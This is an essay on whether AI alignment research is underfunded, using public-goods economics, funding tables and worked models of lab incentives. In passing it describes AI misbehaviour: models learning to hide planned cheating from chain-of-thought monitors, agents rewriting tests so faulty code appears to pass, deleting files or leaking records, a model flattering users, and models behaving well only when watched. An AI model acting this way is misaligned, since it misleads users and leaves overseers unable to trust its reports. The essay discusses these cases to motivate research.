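# Is AI alignment research underfunded? What the economics of public goods says

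## What alignment research is and who pays for it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data and then reward some of its outputs over others, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so the result can differ from what they wanted in ways that are hard to notice. Philanthropists, governments and the companies that develop the most capable models pay for research on this problem. These companies, known in the field as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Economics gives a standard reason to suspect that the three groups together pay too little, which is that most of those who would benefit from the research can do so without paying for it. Whether that reason applies depends on what the research produces and who can use it.

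### Alignment and the wider field of AI safety

Two projects at OpenAI illustrate the work. The company mentioned both in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices.

One project studies the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this text and catch a plan to cheat on a task before the first model carries it out. This method may stop working if training penalises the text itself, because a model that loses reward for writing that it will fake a test result may learn to omit the sentence and fake the result anyway. In published research, OpenAI urged developers not to train on the chain of thought in this way, and it released its tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. In May 2026 it reported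 that it had accidentally done such training, to a limited extent, on some released models. It corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The other project trains agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, to report their own misbehaviour. If the training works, an agent that deletes a file it was told to leave alone will report the deletion, so its overseers don't have to discover every such lapse themselves.

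AI safety is broader than alignment and covers any work to stop AI systems from causing harm. It includes guarding models against theft, preventing criminals from using them, writing regulation, and preparing hospitals or power grids for AI-assisted attacks. Much of this has little to do with alignment. For example, a model that gives a user working instructions for a weapon is doing what that user intends. The Future of Life Institute's survey divides safety work into immediate product safety and forward-looking research, but these categories don't separate alignment from other safety work. The survey counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, as product safety, although it is also an alignment method. Most published spending figures are for AI safety as a whole, so spending on alignment has to be inferred.

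### Is alignment research a public good?

Something is a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Street lighting is a familiar example.

OpenAI's advice against training on the chain of thought has both properties of a public good. Any number of labs can follow it without making it less useful to the others, and because the paper is online, OpenAI cannot reserve the advice for those who helped pay for the research. The benefit to other labs is a spillover, a benefit of one party's research that goes to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers make free-riding possible, which means contributing less because you will benefit from others' contributions anyway. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five labs. It would be worth $20 million to them in total, so the study is worth doing.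 But a lab that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, and each lab does best if the other four pay.

The second property holds only when someone publishes the research. A finding kept inside a lab could serve everyone equally well, but outsiders have no access to it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable but has not released it because the field is moving fast and much remains uncertain. Some funders make release a condition of funding. The Foresight Institute, for example, requires open-source release of all the work it funds under its AI programme, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of donors in the field.

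Secrecy removes only part of the public benefit, however. If a lab uses a secret method to keep its own model from causing a disaster, people who paid nothing are also safer, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. But other labs can't use the method, so their models stay as risky as before.

Using the inputs to the research, however, does leave less for others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab in which safety research, research on stronger models, and paying customers all compete for the same chips. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Researchers' time is also scarce, since a person working on one project is not available for another. Alignment research can still be a public good, just as street lamps use up steel and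 electricity but give free light to everyone on the street. But the scarcity of inputs makes the incentive problem worse, because the lab gives up the chips and the staff while other labs share in whatever it publishes.

Some donors also use the term. Alexander Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that there is "a huge space for philanthropy to fund these public goods" before governments are ready to regulate. He was discussing Redwood Research, an independent research group that he thinks would not exist without philanthropic money.

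### What labs and governments spend

Labs do not publish alignment budgets that can be compared. The Future of Life Institute asked companies approximately how many technical staff were on each team that works mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a group that works on product safety, such as preventing users from talking a model out of its restrictions.

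Outsiders have tried to estimate how much safety research the labs do, without much success. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) counted 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using a language model to sort the titles by topic. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers objected that the count missed a separate Anthropic blog devoted to alignment. They also pointed out that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications is a poor measure of its share of effort. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson 2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Gan's model uses an assumed figure of 5 percent for safety's share of lab computing power.

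Nobody appears to have published a total for government spending on alignment. The published figures are too broad, and the individual schemes are too scattered to add up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for all kinds of AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, but does not separate out alignment. Manifund mentions a more closely related scheme, AI Forge, through which two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, fund university research on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings. Awards are about $1.5 million each. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which companies and philanthropists also contribute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seed grants from the same institute, worth up to £4 million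 in total, for protecting societal systems, which is safety work but not alignment research.

### What philanthropists give

Philanthropic giving is the best documented of the three. The table shows the figures from Manifund's bulletin as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statement of planned commitments |
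| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Aim in a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | Year-end target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
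| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communications to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate; no published totals |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | about 10 | Estimate from a multi-year pledge in euros |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in its predecessor fund |
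| **Total** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

The expected total for 2026 is thus about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. This total is much too high as a measure of funding for alignment research.

Double counting accounts for little of the excess. The Long-Term Future Fund, which preceded the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, so that money appears in two rows. So does the $2.77 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund expects such repeats to leave the overall picture unchanged, and these two are small.

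The estimates are a bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That category covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, and the $250 million in the table is Manifund's projection. The $200 million for Longview, which mostly advises other donors, was a goal. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

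Most of the overstatement, though, probably comes from what the funders count. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total, and descriptions of its $1 billion vary. Manifund's profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruitment post by a Coefficient staff member, describes about $1 billion in AI grantmaking. The most specific account, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), assigns over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. If that account is right, the $1 billion is all AI money, but only part of it is for alignment research, since it also covers areas such as fieldbuilding, which means training programmes, events and career advice.

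Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, and calls this its largest AI safety grant. Redwood Research, which will receive more than $70 million over two years, works partly on alignment and partly on "control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned. Epoch AI, which collects data on the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three years. Because some of these grants run for several years, the sum committed in 2026 is larger than what researchers will spend that year.

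Even a grant to a single research group can be hard to classify. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a nonprofit laboratory, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. The money will pay for more technical researchers as well as a governance division, fellowships and workshops.

Some omissions lower Manifund's total. Its table leaves out a pledge by the chipmaker NVIDIA of computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It also omits some smaller donors and everything the labs spend on their own staff. The NVIDIA pledge would add perhaps $50 million a year, which is not enough to offset the breadth of the Coefficient figure.

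Older estimates depend heavily on definitions. Coefficient reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted only $28 million for technical safety up to October of that year, using the public grants database of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do, received 68 percent of this, leaving about $9 million for everything else, including alignment. The missing months and grants entered late must explain some of the gap between the two totals, but the choice of categories probably explains more.

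*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post gives no source for this number, which is lower than what Coefficient alone reports for that year. Comparing it with the $1.85 billion would suggest eighteenfold growth in two years. A safer figure is the sixfold growth at Coefficient, the largest donor, whose own series keeps to one definition and runs from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

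### Underfunded compared with what?

The AI industry spends far more than philanthropists give to alignment research. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it spends $1.85 billion in about ten days. But those expenses include the cost of serving customers, about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and whatever the company spends on alignment. The comparison shows the difference in scale, and cannot by itself show that alignment research is underfunded.

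Some economists are confident that alignment research is underfunded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls underinvestment in AI safety and alignment research "colossal" because spending is close to zero as a share of the world economy and tiny compared with the AI industry's research budgets. It relies on old figures of about $50 million in spending in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Giving has grown a great deal since then but may still be far too low.

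A ratio of budgets cannot show whether alignment research is underfunded, because the right size for the field depends on how great the danger is and how much further research would achieve. An economist would naturally set funding at the level where one more dollar of research brings one more dollar of total benefit to everyone it affects. Others prefer a fixed share. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The cause of a shortfall matters as much as its size. If labs spend too little because they benefit from one another's work, a rule that makes them all pay could help. It would do much less if the obstacle were a lack of good researchers or doubt that the danger is real. Anyone acting on the claim that alignment research is underfunded therefore needs a standard for adequate funding and an explanation of the shortfall.

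## The view that voluntary funding falls short

The economics of public goods offers a standard for adequate funding and an explanation of why voluntary funding would fall short of it. Economists developed the argument between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly to analyze government services and charity. Applied to alignment research, it implies that companies, donors and governments will together fund too little of it, even if each acts sensibly and all accept that the danger is real.

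### Samuelson's condition

A loaf of bread feeds whoever buys it, so a bakery should keep baking until the next loaf would be worth less to its buyer than it costs to make. With a public good, everybody uses the same unit. Paul Samuelson, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave the corresponding rule in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). Add up what one more unit is worth to every user, and keep producing until that sum has fallen to the cost of the unit. With *n* users, the condition is

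B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ = C,

where Bᵢ is the most that user *i* would give up for one more unit and C is what the unit costs.

The rule is hard to apply because only the users know what the good is worth to them. If a government charged users according to the benefit they reported, each would do best to understate it. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), a post on the history of economics, quotes Samuelson: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary payments would reach the optimum. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, he did not offer a workable alternative.

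Some of Samuelson's first critics thought the theory too pure to be useful. One of them, Stephen Enke, objected that highways, hospitals and most other government services get worse as more people use them. Samuelson agreed, saying that his model was a polar case and that real government activities are mostly blends of public and private goods. Alignment research is a blend too, because a method that one lab keeps secret doesn't benefit the other labs.

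### How voluntary contributors decide

Samuelson's condition describes the best outcome. In "On the Private Provision of Public Goods" (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modelled what happens when people pay voluntarily. Andreoni and Kanbur, in "Twenty surprising years of BBV" (2007), count it among the most influential papers the *Journal of Public Economics* has published.

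Each contributor in the model has a fixed sum of money, keeps some for its own use and gives the rest. It cares only about the amount it keeps and the total that everyone gives. A set of gifts is a voluntary equilibrium if no contributor would gain by changing its own gift while the others' gifts stay the same. *Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) explains that there is exactly one such equilibrium if contributors would spend part of any extra wealth on themselves and part on the public good. Under that condition, the same labs with the same preferences could not reach a more generous equilibrium by luck.

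A contributor stops giving when the next dollar would bring it less than a dollar's worth of benefit. Voluntary funding falls short only because contributors ignore the benefits to everyone else, which Samuelson's condition includes in full.

### Five labs

Suppose that five labs have 100 each, in millions of dollars, say. Each lab values an outcome at

0.9 ln(own use) + 0.1 ln(total alignment research),

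where ln is the natural logarithm. "Own use" covers everything else a lab does with its money, such as building stronger models. The logarithm means that each further dollar adds less value than the one before.

Let *x* be what a lab keeps, *g* what it gives and *G* the total given by all the labs. One more dollar kept adds 0.9/*x* to the lab's value, and one more dollar given adds 0.1/*G*. The lab gives until the two are equal, which happens when *x* = 9*G*. Each lab starts with 100, so *x* = 100 − *g*. The five labs are identical and give the same amount, so *G* = 5*g*. Substituting yields 100 − *g* = 45*g*, so each lab gives 100/46, or 2.17, and the total is 10.9.

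The optimum takes into account the benefit to all five labs. A dollar of research adds 0.1/*G* to the value of each lab, or 0.5/*G* altogether, so the condition becomes 0.9/*x* = 0.5/*G*. This simplifies to 100 − *g* = 9*g*, so each lab should give 10, for a total of 50.

The voluntary total is slightly more than a fifth of the optimum. In the voluntary equilibrium, another dollar of research would be worth a dollar to each of the five labs, or five dollars in total. At the optimum, it would be worth 20 cents to each, and the total would equal its cost, as Samuelson's condition requires. Moving to the optimum would benefit each lab as much as staying in the voluntary equilibrium and receiving almost 9 more for its own use.

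Even so, the labs would not reach the optimum by acting separately. A lab would give 10 if the others gave nothing, and 0.9 less for every 1 they gave, so it would give nothing once they gave 11.1 in total. If the other four each gave their optimal 10, the fifth would therefore keep all its money and still benefit from the 40 they spent on research.

These weights are invented, but the relative shortfall hardly depends on them. If the labs put a weight of 0.05 on research and 0.95 on their own use, they would give 5.2 in total, again about a fifth of the optimum, which would be 25. The shortfall depends much more on how quickly returns diminish. In the example, doubling the total halves what another dollar of research adds. If doubling the total instead cut that to a quarter, and the labs still gave 10.9, the optimum would be only about 24. The model therefore supports the claim that voluntary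 funding is too low more strongly than it supports any estimate of the shortfall.

### Larger groups and richer members

Adding more labs, each with 100, barely changes the voluntary total, while the optimum rises with every newcomer.

| Labs | Voluntary total | Optimum | Voluntary total as share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 11.0 | 100 | 11% |
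| 100 | 11.1 | 1,000 | 1% |

The economist Mancur Olson made group size central to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that in a small group, one member may gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. A large group falls further short of the optimal amount and may get nothing unless someone compels its members to contribute or gives them a separate reward for doing so. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied collective action, notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

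The example supports only part of this. Ten labs fall further short of what would be best for them than five do, but they don't give less in total. Andreoni and McGuire prove that adding members cannot reduce the total if contributors would divide extra wealth between themselves and the public good. Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, similarly objects to Olson that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors.

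Much depends on whether newcomers bring new money. In the table they do. If the original 500 were instead divided among ten labs with 50 each, the voluntary total would fall to 5.5 and the optimum would stay at 50. A single lab with all 500 would give the full 50, because it would receive all the benefit itself. So a new lab with fresh capital does no harm to research funding in this model, but breaking up an existing lab does. (Monopoly has other costs, which the model leaves out.)

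Unequal wealth changes who gives. Suppose one of the five labs has 120 and the others still have 100. The richer lab would give 12 if it were alone. The others stop giving at 11.1, so they contribute nothing and the total is 12, against an optimum of 52. Greater enthusiasm can have the same effect, since a lab with 100 that put a weight of 0.12 on research would also give 12 and be the only contributor.

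Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this model the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If people differ only in wealth, just the richest still contribute, according to the summary of the result by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. If tastes differ too, the people who give are those whose wealth and enthusiasm together make them want the most of the public good.

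Philanthropic funding for AI safety somewhat fits the model, since Coefficient Giving gives far more than any other donor. But wealth is concentrated too, so almost any theory of giving would predict a few dominant donors. And a dozen smaller funders still give, although the model predicts that most of them would stop.

Andreoni presented the result as evidence against the model, at least as a description of charity. Andreoni later pointed out that organisations such as National Public Radio and the American Red Cross have far too many donors to fit the model. Chung (2025) has since built a model in which a substantial share of people keep giving however large the population becomes. The evidence from charities therefore counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which almost nobody gives, but it doesn't show that people give enough.

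### Countries and future people

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose a government cares only about its own citizens, who receive a tenth of the world's benefit from alignment research. It will stop paying for more research when the next dollar would bring its citizens only one dollar of benefit, even though that dollar would bring the world ten dollars of benefit.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations. Whoever takes a safety measure bears its cost, while the benefit crosses borders, so countries as well as companies may invest too little and rely on others. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government may hesitate to spend on safety if it fears that a competitor is spending on offensive AI instead.

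Their comparisons with other global problems support the argument to different degrees. Climate change is the closest fit, because a country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Fossil fuels still dominate despite the harm they do. In global health, the world provided too few critical medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not distribute vaccines fairly. Health differs from the five-lab example, since an outbreak that one country fails to detect can spread to all the others, however much they spend on monitoring.

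Nuclear safety fits less well because it developed mainly through national regulation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements within the United States before it influenced international standards. Countries had a strong reason to act alone, presumably because a reactor accident does most of its damage near the reactor. Alignment research will resemble nuclear safety if failures mostly hurt the developer's own country, but it will resemble climate change if the harm spreads worldwide.

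Blomquist and colleagues also see an exception among the great powers. One very powerful state might gain enough from safe AI to pay for it whatever others do, as in Olson's small groups. They also see drawbacks in calling AI safety a global public good. The label could weaken the accountability of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. It could also discourage companies from doing safety research if others expect them to share the results and bear the costs. Some research may be hard to share in any case. For example, methods for understanding a model's inner workings can help people both oversee it and build a more powerful one, so a government may want to keep such methods from its rivals. Blomquist and colleagues give reasons to expect underfunding but do not measure it.

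The potential shortfall is larger when the benefits to future people are counted. They would benefit if alignment research prevented a catastrophe, even if the methods were obsolete by then, but they cannot donate, vote or sign a contract now. A government can pass some of the cost on to them by borrowing, but only if today's politicians choose to.

In the five-lab example, the optimum of 50 counts only the benefit to the labs. At that point, another dollar of research is worth exactly a dollar to the five labs combined. Any benefit to the public or to later generations makes that research worth more than it costs, so the true optimum is higher than 50. The voluntary total stays at 10.9 as long as those other beneficiaries give nothing. How much higher the optimum is depends on the risk of catastrophe and on the ethical question of how much weight to give people who do not yet exist, including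 whether to count only those who will be born in any case or also those who would never be born if humanity died out.

### Where rival views part ways

The argument depends on several assumptions, and people who doubt that alignment research is underfunded reject different ones.

One assumption behind this view is that a contributor gets no private return, meaning no benefit from its own gift that the others don't share. People who expect labs to fund alignment because it helps sell their products reject this assumption. Labs already employ alignment researchers, but they would fund some research in the voluntary equilibrium even without a private return, so this doesn't settle the question. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, still expects labs to do too little safety research, because much of the cost comes upfront and much of the benefit spills over to others. Trout,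 who works for an AI insurance company, adds that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, competitors would share some of the reputational benefit when a lab prevents such an accident.

The model also assumes that contributors value total funding only for their own benefit from it. Those who think committed donors can fill the gap reject this, since a philanthropist may value the benefit to strangers or enjoy giving. This is probably the model's weakest assumption when applied to philanthropy. Bernheim (1986) found that treating gifts as mattering only through their effect on the total has "untenable implications". Even partial altruism makes a large difference in the example. If each lab valued the other four labs' benefit from the research half as much as its own, the voluntary total would rise from 10.9 to about 31. If it valued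 their benefit as much as its own, the total would reach 50. Altruistic contributors can even give too much, according to *Public goods with altruistic preferences* (2025). But altruism among donors does not change the incentives of a lab that answers to investors.

Contributions must also add up, meaning that a dollar buys the same amount of useful research whoever spends it and however much others have spent. People who doubt that more research money buys more safety reject this assumption. For example, if experienced researchers are scarce, extra money may mostly raise their pay. Defenders of philanthropy may also reject it, because a single well-funded breakthrough could be enough for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues consider that possibility and the opposite one, in which safety depends on the least careful developer. In the second case, a lab gains little from free-riding, because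 cutting its own effort below everyone else's makes it less safe too. Extra spending by the most careful lab would then achieve nothing unless it helped the least careful one. Secrecy would make the shortfall worse than in the example, because labs that hide their results may each pay for the same study.

Finally, the model assumes that contributors choose independently. Supporters of philanthropy can question this too, because a few large funders can easily talk to one another and agree on who pays for what. Some already pool their money in Britain's Alignment Project. An agreement among labs would be harder to keep. If all five promised to give 10, any one could break its promise and keep 100 instead of 90, while total research fell only from 50 to 40. Each lab would prefer to do this, so the agreement would last only if breaking it carried a penalty.

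## The view that labs will pay because alignment sells

The five-lab example assumes that a lab's research benefits the other labs as much as it benefits the lab itself. But a model that doesn't follow instructions is a bad product, and the lab that fixes it can charge for the improvement. On this view, much alignment research is ordinary product development that labs will pay for because it brings in revenue, so donors can leave it to them.

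### Why customers would pay for alignment

When a company asks an agent to fix a faulty program, the agent may instead rewrite the test so that the program only appears to work. The company has paid for nothing, and may not notice until it has shipped the software. An agent that sends confidential records to the wrong person can cost its owner far more than the subscription. These risks grow as agents take on longer tasks, because people check less of the work. If distrust is the main reason companies don't give agents more office work, better alignment enlarges the whole market, and the lab with the most trustworthy agent stands to win much of it.

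Failures hurt the lab as well. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst expects them to affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. Labs also depend on their own models. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine its research and introduce vulnerabilities into future models, because its models already write much of its code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab in that position has a reason to invest in alignment even if its customers are indifferent.

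There is less evidence that safety brings in sales. Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business when investors valued it at $183 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that this emphasis reassures corporate buyers, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Companies may have bought Anthropic's models simply because they were good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. If that is right, a reputation for safety did not stop customers from reacting to quality.

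The general public may react differently from corporate buyers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that talk of safety reminds people of danger. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might make readers think of a crash. A lab that advertises its alignment work may likewise make people more afraid of AI in general. Airlines still have strong reasons to avoid crashes, so the argument counts more against advertising safety than against the idea that failures cost money.

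Some safety commitments lose sales. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But that dispute was about which uses a lab permits. We can learn little from it about demand for alignment, since the government presumably wanted a model that would follow its instructions.

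### Learning from human feedback

The best example for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. The training took about 900 ratings, each a choice between two clips of the robot.

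OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked to explain something to a six-year-old, it might write a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that human raters preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Retraining the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

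For a company that wanted to sell an assistant, this was an excellent investment. But the researchers had developed the method years before there was an assistant to sell, and they published it, so rivals could use it in their own products. The example shows that alignment research can turn out to be very profitable, but not that a lab interested only in profit would have paid for the early work.

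Commercial pressure also favours what customers like, which may differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Bad publicity led OpenAI to fix the fault within days, as the commercial view would predict, but training on users' approval had helped cause it.

### Joint products

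Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out how people behave when one purchase yields both a private benefit to the buyer and a public benefit to everyone. Economists call the two benefits joint products. The buyer keeps spending until

price of one more unit = private benefit to the buyer + buyer's own share of the public benefit.

The private benefit raises spending, but the buyer still leaves out the benefit to everyone else.

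To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each of the five labs also profits from its own alignment research. Each now values an outcome at

0.9 ln(own use) + 0.1 ln(total alignment research) + 0.05 ln(own alignment research).

One more dollar of research adds 0.1/*G* + 0.05/*g* to the value of the lab that pays for it, where *g* is that lab's research spending and *G* is the total across labs. Since *G* = 5*g*, this equals 0.07/*g*. A dollar kept still adds 0.9/(100 − *g*). The two are equal when each lab spends 7.2 on research, for a total of 36.1. At the optimum, the shared benefit counts five times, once for each lab, so a dollar of research is worth 0.15/*g* and each lab should spend 14.3, for a total of 71.4.

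The labs therefore fund 51 percent of the optimal amount of research, up from 22 percent. The shortfall in money barely changes, falling from 39 to 35, because the private return also raises the optimal amount. If the commercial motive were stronger, with a weight of 0.2 on own research instead of 0.05, the labs would fund 79 percent of the optimum.

The private return matters most in large groups. With 100 labs, provision would be 38 percent of the optimum, compared with 1 percent if research were a pure public good. The private return also reduces free-riding. In the original example, a lab whose four rivals all gave the optimal amount would give nothing, but with the private return it would give 6.2.

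Cornes and Sandler use the same ratio of actual to optimal provision and call it an index of easy riding. They prefer "easy" to "free" because most people who rely on others still contribute something. They also show that a contributor may give more when others do, if the private and public benefits reinforce each other. Their example is NATO, where nuclear deterrence protects all members at once, so in the 1960s allies could rely on one another's spending. A later doctrine of flexible response required European members to have conventional forces for their own defence, and these complemented the nuclear forces. Murdoch and Sandler studied nine allies and found that military budgets responded to other members' spending as this theory predicts. Something similar could happen in AI if, for example, a published method for monitoring agents made it worthwhile for each lab to hire people to adapt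 it. The five-lab example leaves out this possibility.

It also treats the private return as a real gain. If a lab's research merely wins customers from the other four, its profit comes at their expense, and the optimum for the group stays at 50. The labs would provide 72 percent of that optimum. With a weight of 0.08 on winning customers, they would reach the optimum unaided, and with a higher weight they would exceed it. So competition could in principle lead to more research than is best for the labs, though perhaps still too little for the public.

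### Who invests when a lab sells to competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of competition in more detail. One provider, such as a lab, sells access to its model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the travel agency's reputation, not the provider's. The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

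The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm can then pay for further training of its own copy. Finally, the firms choose how much to sell, and prices depend on the total amount offered, a setup economists call Cournot competition. More training data reduces accidents, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

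Competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly at its rivals' expense. Tsoy's formulas imply that a safety improvement's value to the firm that makes it, divided by its value to the whole industry, is

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. For every dollar the industry gains, the firm gains $2.33 and its rivals lose $1.33.

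But the firms' customers also gain when costs fall. If we count those gains, the five firms in this example invest slightly too little for society, and they would invest too much only if their products were more alike. Even this comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider has the opposite problem and invests too little. Its safety training helps every firm, but each firm bargains to keep part of the extra profit. Suppose the provider gets half of that profit through a flat subscription fee, and the benefit of its training grows with the square root of the data. It will then invest about a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

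The firms may make up the difference by training their own copies. As long as they do, the finished chatbots are as safe as they would have been with more training by the provider. But each firm then pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for more training by the provider, but they don't reach that deal when they bargain over fees separately.

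Tsoy's model covers only minor errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. The results concern how much a company trains its AI model with existing methods. Inventing a better method is a different investment, because rivals can copy the method but can't use another company's finished AI model for free. Tsoy also assumes a single provider. With several labs, competition for customers could also raise spending on safety, but only on improvements that customers notice.

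### Which research pays for itself

The commercial case is therefore much stronger for some alignment research than for the rest. A lab keeps more of the benefit if buyers can see the improvement and if the harm from a failure would fall on the lab or its customers. The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on these two conditions.

| Research aim | Can buyers see whether it worked? | Who mainly bears the cost of failure? | Share of benefit the lab keeps |
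|---|---|---|---|
| Models that follow instructions | Yes, in everyday use | Customers | High |
| Agents that don't cheat or leak data | Often, but sometimes late | Customers and the lab | Fairly high |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Rarely | The lab and the public | Moderate |
| Detection of models that deceive their overseers | Hardly ever | The public | Low |
| Control of systems more capable than people | Not before such systems exist | The public | Very low |

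Customers can't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when someone is watching. They have no reason to pay extra for the honest model, so the lab can't recover the cost of making sure its model is honest.

The incentive is even weaker for large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and the lab responsible were worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That also limits what compulsory insurance could do.

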